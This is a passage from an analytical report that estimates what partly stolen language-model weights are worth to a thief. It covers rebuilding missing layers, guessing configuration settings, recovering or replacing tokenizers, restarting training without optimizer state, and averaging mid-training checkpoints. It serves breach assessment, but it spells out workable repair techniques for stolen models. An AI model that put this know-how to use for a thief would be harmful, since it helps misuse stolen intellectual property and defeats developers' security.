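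Now suppose the model has L layers and the rebuilt layer is at depth αL. A replacement with random weights will almost certainly put some common part into the stream, and the remaining (1 − α)L layers each double it. The differences between tokens at the output, relative to the common part, are then at most proportional to

( (1 + β) / 2^(1−α) )^L

If 1 + β is smaller than 2^(1−α), this quantity goes to zero as the model gets deeper. All tokens end up with the same vector, and the output is useless. That happens for every layer before the transition point

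α* = 1 − log₂(1 + β)

With β = 0.5, α* is about 0.41, so the first 13 layers of a 32-layer model would be impossible to replace this way. With β = 0.9, only the first two would be. Beyond the transition point, the theorem shows only that some models exist for which no replacement causes the collapse.

The theorem's assumptions are far from the conditions of a real theft. It concerns infinitely deep models without feed-forward parts, with exactly one layer missing and all others unchanged. It also assumes the replacement's weights are drawn at random, whereas training pushes them toward values that work. More fundamentally, according to the proof, every layer doubles the common part regardless of its weights. The intact model would then collapse too, so the theorem cannot explain why only the copy fails.

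The measurements are better evidence. The next table shows Llama2-7B, which has 32 layers, with a single layer missing at different depths.

| Missing layer | Average retention | General knowledge (MMLU) | School mathematics (GSM8K) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 45.8% | 20.2% |
| 1st | 31% | 24.3% | 0.0% |
| 17th | 37% | 43.2% | 0.0% |
| 21st | 51% | 49.4% | 0.0% |
| 25th | 69% | 49.7% | 0.8% |
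| 29th | 80% | 50.8% | 6.9% |
| 31st | 86% | 50.6% | 15.8% |
| All | 31% | 24.5% | 0.0% |

Huang and colleagues put the transition at the fourteenth layer in this model and at the twenty-fourth in Mistral 7B, which also has 32 layers. In two smaller models, Phi-2 and Phi-1.5, only the first two layers were hard to rebuild, and retention reached 56 percent when the attacker lacked the next two instead. In the smallest model, with 350 million parameters, the middle layers were the hardest to rebuild. Missing early layers is usually worse for the thief than missing later ones, but where this stops being true varies too much to predict from the number of layers.

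### Reasons to doubt that early layers are out of reach

The attacker in these experiments always initialized the missing layers with random numbers. This may be worse than skipping those layers, which would add nothing to the residual stream, because random layers add noise that every later layer receives.

When the 17th layer of Llama2-7B was missing and had to be rebuilt, for example, the resulting model solved no mathematics problems and its average score was little better than guessing. Yet in pruning experiments by Gromov and colleagues and by Shrestha and colleagues, similar models kept most of their performance after losing one or two layers outright. A thief would therefore probably do better to leave out the 17th layer than to rebuild it in this way. This is an inference from separate experiments, since Huang and colleagues did not compare the two approaches.

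Results for Mistral 7B support the same conclusion. When only the 31st layer was missing, the rebuilt model's score in school mathematics fell from 38.2 to 0.3 percent. Shrestha and colleagues' healed version, which lacked eight layers, scored 11.3 percent, though its training included far more mathematics. Even so, a copy missing one layer should not do worse than one missing eight, which suggests that the rebuilding method caused much of the damage.

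Skipping missing layers is less likely to work at the very start of the model, where the critical layers usually are. Depending on the model, a thief might be able to leave out the third and fourth layers, but probably not the first.

The attacker also had very little training text. Each example had at most 512 tokens, so 51,000 examples came to no more than 26 million tokens. One layer of Llama2-7B has about 200 million weights, so the attacker had at most one token for every eight weights to rebuild, though the training went over the same text five times. The largest training set held at most 256 million tokens, about 0.01 percent of the two trillion Meta used to train Llama 2. The training settings were typical of fine-tuning, which makes small adjustments to weights that already work, and were not designed for building a layer from nothing.

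In one version of the attack, the attacker could record what the protected layers produced and train the replacements to match it directly, without involving the rest of the model. (A thief who can only use a paid service would not see these values.) Copying two layers from examples of their input and output should be much easier than working backward from finished answers, but this version failed just as completely, with 22 percent retention on Llama2-70B. This result also makes a shortage of examples or training seem a likelier explanation than some property of early layers that makes them impossible to copy.

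These results suggest only that a thief who lacks the first layers, fills them with random numbers and collects a few hundred thousand answers should expect nothing usable. The results don't show what a thief could do with a few hundred million answers.

A thief could afford to buy that many. At $20 per million tokens, the price of Claude Opus 5.5, the 256 million tokens of the largest test would cost about $5,000. Buying 94 billion tokens, as many as NVIDIA used to heal its half-depth Llama, would cost about $1.9 million, plus the roughly $3 million estimated earlier for training on them. If that were enough to repair the fragment, the fragment would be worth about $55 million to a thief whose best alternative was to wait for a free model at a cost of $60 million. But no experiment described here shows that it would be enough, and the developer might notice purchases on that scale.

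A developer can test how serious a particular gap is with a score that Huang and colleagues call distillation difficulty, which requires no training. The developer fills the missing part with random numbers and measures the model's average error in predicting text. On 1,500 samples, Llama2-7B's error was 11.1 with the first layer replaced and 3.1 with the 31st replaced. Treating all of Llama's 32,000 tokens as equally likely would give an error of ln 32,000, or about 10.4, so the model with its first layer replaced did worse than uniform guessing.

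This score was a good predictor of the outcome of rebuilding in the larger models, with correlations as strong as −0.98, but a poor one in the smallest. The reasoning behind the score also assumes that the thief's training changes the weights only slightly, which is plausible when the thief has little data compared with the size of the model. A low error without the missing part is therefore strong evidence that the thief can repair the copy with little training, but a high error is weaker evidence that the thief will fail, because a well-funded thief could train for much longer.

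### When a public model fills the gap

An older set of experiments seems to contradict the finding about early layers. Zhang and colleagues tested five published ways of protecting part of an image classifier, and in most cases their attacker rebuilt a model nearly as good as the original. The attacker saw only the category the classifier chose for each picture and could make only a limited number of queries, less than 1 percent of the size of the training set (fewer than 500 for CIFAR-10). The table gives the rebuilt classifiers' accuracy on CIFAR-10 for two network designs.

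| What the attacker lacked | ResNet18 | AlexNet |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 95.9% | 83.7% |
| The last layer | 87.6% | 77.2% |
| The first four layers | 93.9% | 63.6% |
| The largest 1% of the weights | 89.9% | 66.0% |
| A random fifth of the layers | 92.6% | 76.9% |
| Everything | 19.9% | 24.4% |

Across 12 combinations of networks and image datasets, attacks on these four kinds of partly protected model were 3.8 to 4.0 times as accurate as attacks on a fully protected one. Attacks using the entire model were 4.3 times as accurate. A developer would have had to protect 82 to 95 percent of the computation, depending on the scheme, to reduce the attacks' accuracy to the level seen with full protection.

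For ResNet18, losing the first four layers did less harm than losing the last one, the reverse of what happened in the language models. This is probably because the developer had fine-tuned these classifiers from a public model, so the attacker could fill the gap with weights from a public model of the same design. The language-model attacker had only random numbers to use. Fine-tuning often changes the early layers of an image classifier very little, so the public weights would have been close substitutes for the missing ones.

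An attacker who started from the public model but had none of the developer's own weights reached only 19.9 percent accuracy on ResNet18. The attack worked because it combined stolen weights, public weights and a few hundred answers. Classifying pictures into ten categories is much simpler than answering questions in text, so the attack's high accuracy is weak evidence about how completely a thief could restore a language model.

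Zhang and colleagues then designed a defense that tests the same explanation. They left the public model unchanged and exposed, and stored everything learned from private data in small additional parts, which they protected. The attacker therefore had most of the weights, but only ones that anyone could download. Under this defense, the rebuilt ResNet18 was only 31.4 percent accurate. On average, attacks did 1.2 times as well as they did against full protection, although only about 5 percent of the computation was protected.

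*TEESlice* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) extended the defense to language models fine-tuned with LoRA. LoRA leaves the original weights unchanged and stores the changes as small extra matrices, often in a separate file. File sizes can therefore badly mislead investigators. A thief who took every large weight file but missed the small one has only the public model. Because that model is free, the small file alone may be enough to give a thief the whole product.

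If the developer fine-tuned all the weights of a public model, a missing file matters much less than it would in a model trained from scratch. The thief can replace the missing layers with the same layers from the public model and correct the differences with further training.

Wu, Hao and Lim tested this more recently in *An Empirical Study on the Resilience of Partial Merging*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026. They studied an arrangement in which several companies fine-tune the same public image model and share its lower layers, normally 75 percent of the total, so that all of them benefit. Each company keeps its upper layers private. Their attack, ModelPirate, trains a substitute for another company's private layers using about 100 questions.

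The table shows its accuracy in recognizing 47 kinds of texture, where guessing would score about 2 percent. The attacker had the victim's own lower layers in the top row and only a blend of several companies' layers in the bottom row.

| Lower layers available | Substitute starts from the public model | Attacker designs a substitute |
|---|---|---|
| The victim's own | 85.2% | 37.3% |
| A blend | 2.7% | 2.4% |

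The attacker needed both the victim's layers and the public weights to do well. The two columns also differ in whether the attacker knew the structure of the missing part, so the public weights may not explain the whole gap between 37 and 85 percent. Results for other models were less consistent. With a larger model and satellite images, having the victim's layers lowered accuracy from 93.8 to 52.5 percent. Wu and colleagues conclude that sharing only some of the layers reduces exposure but does not guarantee privacy.

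Most leading closed models are not fine-tunes of another company's public model, so a thief has no obvious source for the missing layers. But if a developer publishes a model and continues training it in private, the thief has access to a model closely related to the private version. Investigators should find out whether any published model shares part of the stolen model's training history. An unrelated public model of the same size would probably be a poor substitute, because separately trained models encode information differently in the residual stream, but none of these studies tested such a substitution.

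### A better copy for attacking the original

Stolen layers can also help a thief who wants to fool the original model rather than replace it. Qaiss, Horvath and colleagues (2026), in *ML Models Are Not Ciphers*, studied attempts to infer a model's weights from a chip's power consumption. The attack recovers layers in order, starting with the first, and each layer is harder to recover than the one before. In an 11-layer image classifier, 500 measurements were enough to approximate the second layer, but the fifth took 5,000. In a 21-layer classifier, 200,000 measurements and more than $5,000 of computing did not recover the whole model. An attacker who stops partway therefore has the early layers but lacks the late ones, which the language-model experiments suggest are easier to rebuild.

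The researchers kept the layers they had recovered, set the others to random values, and trained the resulting model on up to 50,000 labeled pictures. The more layers they had recovered, the fewer pictures they needed to come within 1.1 percentage points of the original model's accuracy. The pictures came with correct labels, so this repair did not need answers from the original model.

They then used the repaired copies to produce adversarial examples, altered pictures like those in Rakin and colleagues' attack. All the copies were about as accurate as the original, but pictures made with copies that had more stolen layers fooled the original more often. This is direct evidence that a copy's resemblance to the original matters more for attacks than its accuracy.

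Qaiss and colleagues simulated the power measurements without noise. With a realistic amount of noise, they exactly recovered only about a third of the weights in the first layer of another classifier, and they consider their methods unlikely to work on large language models. The results for partly stolen copies do not depend on how the thief obtained the layers, although they too come from small image classifiers. If these results carry over to language models, a developer could reduce the danger by retiring the stolen model, because the thief could no longer attack the original or collect new answers from it to repair the copy.

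## Weights without the tokenizer, configuration or optimizer state

A thief who has every weight may still lack the configuration and code, the tokenizer, or the optimizer state. The weights contain everything the model learned, so making up for the missing files mostly takes engineering rather than training. For a model of a familiar design, this would probably take days or weeks of skilled work. The time is less certain for a model with an unusual design or an unpublished tokenizer.

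### What names and shapes reveal

Without the configuration and code, the weights are thousands of named arrays, but a thief can work out most of how to combine them from their names and shapes. An early conversion program for llama.cpp, software that runs open models on ordinary computers, had a fallback for weights that came without any settings. The copy archived by Debian, a project that distributes free software, reads the vocabulary size and the width of the residual stream from the shape of the embedding table. It counts the layers by looking for numbered names until one is missing.

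The program could not read the number of attention heads this way, so it estimated it by dividing the width of the stream by 128. That works for most Llama models, but for OpenLLaMA 3B, whose stream has 3,200 values, it gives 25 heads instead of the actual 32. The llama.cpp update *rework convert.py to read hyper-parameters from config.json* made the program use the configuration file where one exists, so that it could convert OpenLLaMA 3B and other non-standard designs.

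Debian's *gguf.md*, the specification of a common file format for running models, lists the settings a program needs besides the weights. The settings on that list that can't be worked out from the shapes of the weight tensors are roughly the ones a thief would have to guess.

| Setting | What names and shapes show | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Layers, stream width, vocabulary size | The exact numbers | Nothing |
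| Feed-forward width, number of experts | The exact numbers | Nothing |
| Attention heads | The combined width of all heads | The width of each head |
| Position encoding | Usually nothing | The method and its constants |
| Routing | The number of experts to choose from | How many to use, and how to weight them |
| Normalization constant, limits on extreme values | Nothing | The values |

The shapes of Llama-2-70B's weight matrices, for example, don't determine how many attention heads it has. Its query matrix has 8,192 rows and its key matrix has 1,024, so eight query heads must share each key head. But 64 query heads of 128 values would produce the same shapes as 128 heads of 64 values. In practice, a thief would have only a few plausible head widths to try.

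Position encoding leaves less of a trace. Most current models mark a token's position by rotating pairs of values within each head, and pair i turns by the angle

θ_i = b^(−2i/d)

for every token, where d is the width of the head and b is a constant. The original Llama used b = 10,000. For Mixtral, a 2023 model from the French company Mistral, the programmers of the converter entered 1,000,000 by hand. In a head of 128 values, the fastest pair turns at the same speed with either constant, but the slowest turns about 93 times too fast if a thief uses 10,000 for Mixtral. Such a copy would probably handle neighboring words well and lose track of distant ones.

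A thief can cheaply test guesses about the missing settings by running the model on ordinary text, which it predicts better with the right settings. If ten settings are unknown and each has three plausible values, there are 3¹⁰, or 59,049, combinations. At RAND's figure of half a cent per thousand tokens, testing each combination on 2,000 tokens would cost about $590, and adjusting one setting at a time would take far fewer tests. An operation that the thief doesn't think to test is harder to recover.

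### Mixtral and miqu

Outsiders have twice got a Mistral model running with little or no help from the company. *Mixtral of experts* (Willison, 2023) reports that on December 8, 2023, Mistral posted a link to an 87 GB download containing Mixtral 8x7B, with no explanation. VentureBeat's *Mistral AI bucks release trend by dropping torrent link* quotes a consultant who said the company was known for releasing models "without any paper, blog, code or press release". It also cites a Reddit user who had already described the model as having eight experts, two of which process each token.

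A group called DiscoResearch soon built a working version with the help of another developer's earlier attempt. *Mixtral 7b 8 Expert* reports scores of 71.7 percent on MMLU and 57.1 percent on GSM8K. By December 10, two days after the release, its users were arguing about the details.

The argument concerned the routing rule. Mistral's download included a short settings file with the number of experts, but not the formula for weighting their outputs. Let s_e be the router's score for expert e. The outsiders tried two formulas:

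p_e = exp(s_e) / Σ exp(s_j), summed over the two chosen experts

p_e = exp(s_e) / Σ exp(s_j), summed over all eight experts

If the second formula gives the chosen experts weights of 0.3 and 0.2, the first gives them 0.6 and 0.4. The balance between the two experts is the same, but under the second formula the layer adds only half as much to the residual stream. A thief can't tell from the shapes of the weights which formula is right.

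DiscoResearch first used the second formula and then switched to the first. In the discussion *Really appreciate the work put into this!*, a user complained that the model had got worse overnight and now failed a riddle. A developer replied that the new version scored a few percent higher on benchmarks, but agreed that the change was probably a mistake. bjoernp (2023) then offered users the old formula again in *Update modeling_moe_mistral.py*. Mistral later published the first formula, which was the one that had scored higher. The model had worked well enough with the wrong formula for a user to prefer it, but ordinary benchmarks were enough to identify the correct one.

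General principles would not have been enough to work out which formula the model uses, because other models use the second one. In *Reason for norm_topk_prob=false?*, sohampnow asked why the open model OLMoE uses the second formula, and one of the model's developers answered that they had never compared the two and had kept a software library's default.

Mistral AI published its own description of Mixtral on December 11, in *Mixtral of experts* (2023). A model page on Hugging Face dates llama.cpp's support for Mixtral to December 13, so llama.cpp's version, unlike DiscoResearch's, could draw on official information.

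The second model leaked when a user called Miqu Dev posted it as miqu-1-70b on or about January 28, 2024, according to VentureBeat's *Mistral CEO confirms leak of new open source AI model*. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed within days that a customer's employee had leaked it. It was a compressed copy of an older model that Mistral had made by retraining Llama 2.

This thief released more than bare weights. PromptLayer's *miqu-1-70b* lists the leaked copy as a GGUF file, a format that stores the settings and tokenizer with the weights. But the copy had only about 5 bits per weight, and the file suited one family of programs. A developer known as 152334H expanded the weights to 16 bits and rearranged them for the standard library. This could not restore the lost precision, but it made the model much easier to train further.

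The difficult part was rearranging the weights, because different programs store the rows of the attention matrices in different orders, and a matrix has the same shape whatever the order. 152334H said the new conversion was arranged "less wrongly" than someone else's earlier one. The new conversion scored 74.0 percent on MMLU and 70.4 percent on GSM8K. Huang and colleagues measured 63.1 and 53.2 percent for Llama2-70B, the public model of the same size and design, so the leaked copy was clearly worth having at the time.

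### Custom designs

Neither case shows what would happen with a 2026 frontier model. Miqu had the structure of Llama 2, Mixtral added experts to a well-known design, and both came with at least some settings. A leading closed model may have parts its developer has never described.

A thief could detect some of those parts from the weight file, because a component with its own weights leaves a named array there, and both the name and the shape are clues. If Moonshot had kept the Attention Residuals of Kimi K3 secret, for example, a thief would still have found their learned weights and wondered what they were for. Components without weights are harder to detect. In Meta's Llama 4, the router's scores multiply each expert's input rather than its output, and the weight files don't record that choice.

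The layer names may also be unhelpful. The old llama.cpp converter stopped with an error when it did not recognize a model's layer names, and suggested supplying the configuration file. A person could usually work out an unfamiliar naming scheme, but this would take longer if the developer had replaced all the names with random codes.

The missing code is also fairly short. The two main code files of Kimi K2.7 Code total about 130 kB, or a few thousand lines, and most of what such files do is standard. A capable team could probably reconstruct them in weeks, but this estimate is based on the size of the task, since none of these cases involved an undocumented frontier design. Losing a few percent of performance would matter more at the frontier than it did for Mixtral. The thief wants the stolen model because it is slightly better than a free one, and a small mistake in the reconstruction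 could erase that advantage.

Investigators can often avoid estimating what the weights are worth on their own. Many employees have access to the configuration and code, and transfer logs may not show that these were stolen. Unless there is good evidence that the thief could not reach them, it is safer to assume that the thief has them.

### What fails without the tokenizer

Without the tokenizer, a thief has an embedding table of perhaps 200,000 rows and doesn't know which piece of text each row represents. The model still runs, but its inputs and outputs are unlabelled numbers. Anthropic's beginner lesson *Tokens and embeddings* describes a model as locked to its tokenizer.

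For many models, a thief could download the missing tokenizer. *Tokens, the oft-overlooked appetizer* (2024) collected the published vocabularies of a range of models and found that several were identical. Some closed models also have public vocabularies. A teaching page from the University of New Mexico gives the vocabulary of GPT-5 as o200k_base, with 200,019 tokens, and that of GPT-4 as cl100k_base, with 100,277. The number of rows in a stolen embedding table would therefore suggest which vocabulary to try first. Fine-tuned models usually keep the tokenizer of their base model. The first instructions that 152334H published for running miqu used the tokenizer of Llama 2.

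A substitute tokenizer does not have to match the original perfectly. Mistral AI's *Model Card for Mixtral-8x7B* invites corrections to the Hugging Face library's version of the tokenizer, which does not always give the same results as Mistral's own, but people used the model with that version anyway.

### Recovering an unpublished vocabulary

Anthropic does not publish the tokenizers of its recent Claude models, so these are a good test of how much outsiders can find out. Work on this kind of problem began with *Privacy Side Channels in Machine Learning Systems* (2023), which recovered the whole vocabulary of GPT-2 using only queries to the model. Filler text made of strings that are each one token takes up less of the model's fixed context window than text made of strings that are each two tokens, so the model's answer shows which kind it received. The attack needed 819,869,857 queries.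 If each one filled GPT-2's window of 1,024 tokens, the same attack would cost about $4 million at RAND's price of half a cent per thousand tokens.

Information about tokenizers soon became easier to get. *The Worst (But Only) Claude 3 Tokenizer* (Rando and Tramèr, 2024) showed that Anthropic's service streamed Claude 3's answers one token at a time, so anyone could see how a text was split into tokens by asking Claude to repeat it.

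By November 2026, outsiders had got much further with *ctok*, a free program on PyPI that computes how many tokens Claude models use for a text without contacting Anthropic. Its developer used the counts returned by Anthropic's token-counting service to identify 48,813 pieces of the vocabulary used from Claude 3 to Claude Opus 4.6, and 15,283 pieces of its successor. For the older vocabulary, the program gave the right count for all but one of 962,054 texts in 350 languages. The developer had used those texts to build the program, but it was also right on all 250 programming documents in a separate sample.

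A recovered vocabulary can go out of date. *Claude Token Counter, now with model comparisons* (Willison, April 2026) noted that Claude Opus 4.7 appeared to be the first Claude model with a changed tokenizer, which turned the same text into up to 1.35 times as many tokens. The program on PyPI covered the new tokenizer within seven months.

Even with correct token counts, a thief would lack a working tokenizer. The counting service does not show where one token ends and the next begins, and the program lists pieces of text without their row numbers in the embedding table. The thief would have to match each piece to its row. This is like breaking a substitution cipher in which every symbol stands for a fixed piece of text, but the thief has the advantage of a model of which symbols tend to follow which. *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* (2025) found that the weights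 alone give some information about how a model's first layers join tokens into words, so they may offer further clues. None of these studies involved labelling the rows of an unknown table, so the claim that it would take weeks rather than years is an inference.

The thief may not need all the labels. *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness* (2026) found that models rebuild whole words in their internal states when text arrives one character at a time, which helps explain why they still understand it. A thief who had identified only the rows for single characters could therefore get text into the model, though probably with some loss of quality.

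### Replacing the tokenizer

A thief might instead give the model a new tokenizer. Goddard and Neto (2025), in *Training-Free Tokenizer Transplantation via Orthogonal Matching Pursuit*, do this without any training. They take a second model that already uses the desired vocabulary and describe each new token as a mixture of a few tokens that both models share:

e_new ≈ c₁e₁ + c₂e₂ + … + c_k e_k

Applying the same coefficients c₁ to c_k to the first model's vectors for the shared tokens then gives a vector for the new token. The method works because the shared tokens' vectors form roughly similar patterns in different models.

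*Tucano 2 Cool* (2026) replaced the 151,000-token vocabulary of three small Qwen3 models with a 49,000-token one designed for Portuguese. The models kept much of their performance on hard tests but did worse on easier ones that depend on fluent prediction of text. The method requires knowing which rows of the embedding table belong to tokens that both vocabularies share, so a thief can't start with it if the table is unlabelled. It helps a thief who has already recovered part of the vocabulary fill in the rest.

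The remaining option is to train a new embedding table and output head while leaving the layers unchanged. In a model like Kimi K2.7 Code, the two would hold about 2.4 billion weights, a small fraction of the total. The experiments on missing early layers suggest that this may not be easy, but they did not test it.

A missing tokenizer is hardest to replace when it is new and private and the model is unreleased, because the thief has no service to query. Developers tend to reuse tokenizers, though, as Anthropic did for about two years. If the stolen model shares its tokenizer with a public model, the missing tokenizer should hardly affect the rating.

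Conversational models also need a chat template, a short program that marks where each speaker's turn begins and ends. NobodyWho's *What's in a GGUF* puts the template for Google's Gemma 4 at about 250 lines. Without its template, a model may ramble or fail to use tools properly. An obvious remedy would be to fine-tune the model on a new format, which would cost little compared with the model itself.

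### Restarting without the optimizer state

Nobody needs the optimizer state to run a model or to fine-tune it. The page for 152334H's conversion of Miqu lists 25 fine-tuned models and 13 sets of add-on weights that other people made from it. They started from a compressed copy with no optimizer state.

The state matters only for continuing the original training run exactly where it stopped, and even then not for long. Adam updates its average of gradients at every step by keeping a fraction β₁ of the old value, and its average of squared gradients by keeping a fraction β₂. After n steps, what remains of the starting values is

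β₁ⁿ and β₂ⁿ

With the common decay settings of 0.9 and 0.95, the optimizer's two running averages keep less than 0.003 percent and about 0.6 percent of their starting values after 100 steps. Large training runs have many thousands of steps, so a thief who starts both averages at zero soon has nearly the same averages the developer would have had.

*Simple and Scalable Strategies to Continually Pre-train Large Language Models* (2024) tested this. The researchers took a model of 405 million parameters, trained on 300 billion tokens, and continued its training on another 40 billion tokens from a different collection, once with its optimizer state and once without. The two runs' errors differed slightly at first, but by the end the difference was no larger than chance would produce. The model was tiny by current standards, but the argument about fading averages does not depend on size. The researchers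 also point out that published models rarely come with their optimizer state.

Restarting training can also make the model worse at first, because of the learning rate. Developers lower the rate toward the end of training, and anyone who wants the model to learn much more has to raise it again, which is called re-warming. *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* (2026) describes a large jump in error during the first steps of fine-tuning, which was worse at higher learning rates. After further training the error fell below its starting point, so the higher rates were still the better choice. A thief with very little data might run out before the model recovered.

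The thief does not have to get the details of the restart right. *Scaling Law with Learning Rate Annealing* (2024) predicts the error L from the history of the learning rate:

L = L₀ + A · S₁^(−α) − C · S₂

S₁ is the sum of the learning rates over all steps, S₂ measures how far and for how long the rate has fallen, and the other letters are constants fitted to experiments. Changing the length of the re-warming barely changes either sum, so it should barely change the final error. This agrees with 2023 experiments by Gupta and colleagues, in which a slower re-warming only made the curve smoother.

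The missing optimizer state is a minor expense for a thief who wants to continue training. In the earlier examples, the original training used 15 trillion tokens and cost $500 million, so if the thief wasted 40 billion tokens on the restart, the loss would be about $1.3 million. The actual loss would be smaller, because the model would still learn from most of that training.

### A model inside the optimizer files

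Stealing files labeled "optimizer state" can be much more serious than the label suggests, because they often include a 32-bit copy of the weights. Rounding that copy to 16 bits gives the ordinary weights, with no training and hardly any computing, so the thief can have the complete model without stealing the files labeled as weights.

The thief may still have to split flattened lists of numbers back into matrices. For a known design, the configuration would supply the matrices' shapes.

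With β₁ = 0.9, Adam's average of gradients mostly reflects the last ten steps or so, and with β₂ = 0.95, its average of squared gradients mostly reflects about the last 20. The weights, however, are the result of every step since training began. Someone with only the averages knows in which direction the weights were last moving, but cannot calculate the weights themselves. The files may reveal the sizes of the matrices, which is of some interest to a competitor, but a thief could not repair them into a working model.

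Investigators therefore need to know what the stolen files contained, regardless of the file names. They can't work this out from the size of a transfer, because the 32-bit weights and each of Adam's averages are the same size. The engineers who run the training software can usually tell them in minutes.

### Encrypted shards

Properly encrypted files are worth nothing to a thief who lacks the key. Their contents look like random numbers, so the thief can't heal the model or use it as a starting point for training. Guessing the key isn't feasible, because a 256-bit key has 2²⁵⁶ possible values, and a machine that tried a billion billion of them every second would need on the order of 10⁵¹ years. In the formula for worth, the residual cost is therefore the full cost of getting a model some other way.

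If the stolen weights are encrypted, the rating depends on whether the thief can also get the key. Encrypting stored files protects against someone who copies the disks, but a server has to decrypt the weights before it can run the model. An intruder who controlled such a server may have been able to read the key or the decrypted weights from its memory. Some storage systems also decrypt files automatically for any account with permission to read them. An intruder using a stolen account with that permission would have received unencrypted files, even if the developer's records describe them as encrypted.

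The thief can also keep the encrypted files in case the key leaks later. If it leaks after a year, the thief can decrypt the weights, although free models may have caught up by then and the weights may be worth much less. Changing the key after the breach protects only the copies the developer still holds, because the old key will always open the stolen files. The developer should therefore re-encrypt its own copies and destroy every copy of the old key, including any in backups.

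## Checkpoints from the middle of training and shards from different moments

Developers can save a great many checkpoints throughout training, so a thief who copies every file of one may still not have the finished model. In November 2026 the research institute Ai2 released Olmicro, five small models of 275 million to 2.7 billion parameters. *Introducing Olmicro* (Wiggers, 2026) describes them as material for studying how models learn, and *Ai2 の Olmicro* (oaoage, 2026) reports that Ai2 published 1,707 checkpoints from the middle of their training. A thief who copies files while training continues may also get shards from different moments. In both cases the thief has a full set of weights, and the work needed to repair them depends on how much training was left and whether the parts fit together.

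### Where in training a checkpoint can fall

Developers train language models in phases. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) describes pre-training as training on a massive, diverse collection of text, and post-training as training on a much smaller collection aimed at the model's intended use. Mid-training comes between the two and mixes general text with more specialized material such as code, mathematics and examples of instructions. For Ai2's Olmo 3, *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (2026) lists checkpoints up to step 1,413,814 in the first stage, 47,600 in the second and 11,921 in the third, so pre-training, the first stage, took 96 percent of the steps before post-training.

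The learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment to the weights, also changes during training. Many developers hold it constant for most of the run and lower it near the end, which is called decay or annealing. NVIDIA trained one of its models on 25 trillion tokens and lowered the rate over the last 5 trillion, according to *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026).

Post-training usually starts with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers. Reinforcement learning often follows. In this stage, the model writes its own answers and training makes the highly rated ones more likely. A checkpoint from before post-training is called a base model. It continues whatever text it receives and has had little or no training as an assistant.

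### Half the training buys most of the quality

A model improves quickly at first and then more and more slowly. Researchers describe this with scaling laws, which predict a model's average error L in guessing the next token from its number of parameters N and the number of training tokens D:

L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

In the best-known version, which Hoffmann and colleagues published in 2022, E is 1.69, A is 406.4, B is 410.7, α is 0.34 and β is 0.28. Only the last term changes during a run. The table applies the law to a 70-billion-parameter model and the earlier example of a $500 million run on 15 trillion tokens.

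| Share of tokens | Spent so far | Still to spend | Predicted error | Predicted perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $50M | $450M | 1.934 | 6.91 |
| 50% | $250M | $250M | 1.875 | 6.52 |
| 90% | $450M | $50M | 1.860 | 6.42 |
| 100% | $500M | 0 | 1.857 | 6.41 |

The second half of the run costs as much as the first but lowers perplexity by less than 2 percent. Developers pay for it anyway because a smaller model trained for longer can do the same work as a larger one and is cheaper to run. *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) notes that a fixed training budget is best spent at about 20 tokens per parameter, while recent commercial models use hundreds or thousands. The model in the table uses about 214.

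The halfway checkpoint's value therefore depends on how good a model the thief wants. Matching the finished model's quality would still cost $250 million. But the checkpoint is already nearly as good, so it is useful to a thief who can accept slightly lower quality, as long as it beats the best free model.

The thief's alternatives are also worse than usual because the model is unreleased. Suppose the developer plans to release it in four months, and a free model of equal quality will follow three months later. Waiting seven months for the free model costs the thief $140 million, at the earlier figure of $20 million a month. The 90 percent checkpoint needs $50 million of further training, so it is worth $90 million. The halfway checkpoint is worth nothing to a thief who wants the full quality, because finishing it would cost more than waiting.

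The scaling law somewhat overestimates the performance of checkpoints saved while the learning rate is still high, because Hoffmann and colleagues fitted it to runs in which the rate had come down by the end. Their runs were also much smaller than today's. And two checkpoints with almost the same average error can differ greatly in a particular skill.

*How2Everything* (2026) measured one such skill, writing step-by-step instructions, in checkpoints of Ai2's OLMo 2 models.

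| Share of pre-training steps | OLMo 2 1B | OLMo 2 7B |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| 5% | 0.56 | 2.61 |
| 10% | 0.76 | 4.74 |
| 20% | 0.80 | 7.10 |
| 40% | 0.96 | 7.66 |
| 60% | 1.51 | 8.39 |
| 80% | 1.49 | 8.84 |
| 100% | 1.59 | 10.43 |

The larger model reached 68 percent of its final pre-training score in the first fifth of the steps. It then improved slowly until the last fifth, when it gained almost as much as in the previous three fifths together. Each score comes from a single checkpoint, so part of that jump may be noise.

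The smaller model changed far more after pre-training. Mid-training raised its score from 1.59 to 6.39, and post-training then lowered it slightly, to 5.96. A thief who stole this model's last pre-training checkpoint would have had a model that had received nearly all of its training compute but scored only about a quarter as high as the finished one. One small model's results on a single test are weak evidence for any general figure, but they show that which phase a checkpoint comes from can matter more than the percentage of training it has completed.

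### The final phase, and what averaging can replace

While the learning rate is high, each step overshoots a little, and the weights keep moving around a good solution without settling. Lowering the rate lets them settle. Someone with several checkpoints from the same stretch of training can get a similar effect by averaging them.

Let θ₀ be the weights at the first of these checkpoints and Δ_i the change between checkpoint i − 1 and checkpoint i. The plain average of the first checkpoint and the k that follow is

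θ̄ = θ₀ + Σ (1 − i/(k + 1)) · Δ_i, summed over i from 1 to k

In an average of checkpoints, the earliest changes to the weights count almost in full and the latest hardly at all, much as if the developer had steadily lowered the learning rate over the same period. The match is only approximate, because a lower rate would also have changed the updates that followed. *WSM* (2025) derives this connection and uses it to convert various schedules for lowering the rate into ways of averaging checkpoints.

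NVIDIA used averaged checkpoints to estimate how good Nemotron 3 Super would be without first lowering the learning rate. While the rate was constant, averaged checkpoints scored 2 to 4 points higher than single ones. This advantage shrank as NVIDIA lowered the rate, and had nearly disappeared by the end. Averaging therefore helps little once the rate has come down, and *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) reports only small gains from it at that stage, mostly in German.

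Averaging takes almost no computing, so a thief who took several neighboring checkpoints from the constant-rate phase can combine them into a better model than the latest one alone. Investigators who find that an intruder copied a folder of checkpoints shouldn't dismiss the older ones as duplicates. But averaging can't supply skills the model had not yet learned. If much of the finished model's skill comes from the specialized data used in mid-training, as OLMo 2 1B's did on the test of instruction following, the thief has to do that training too.

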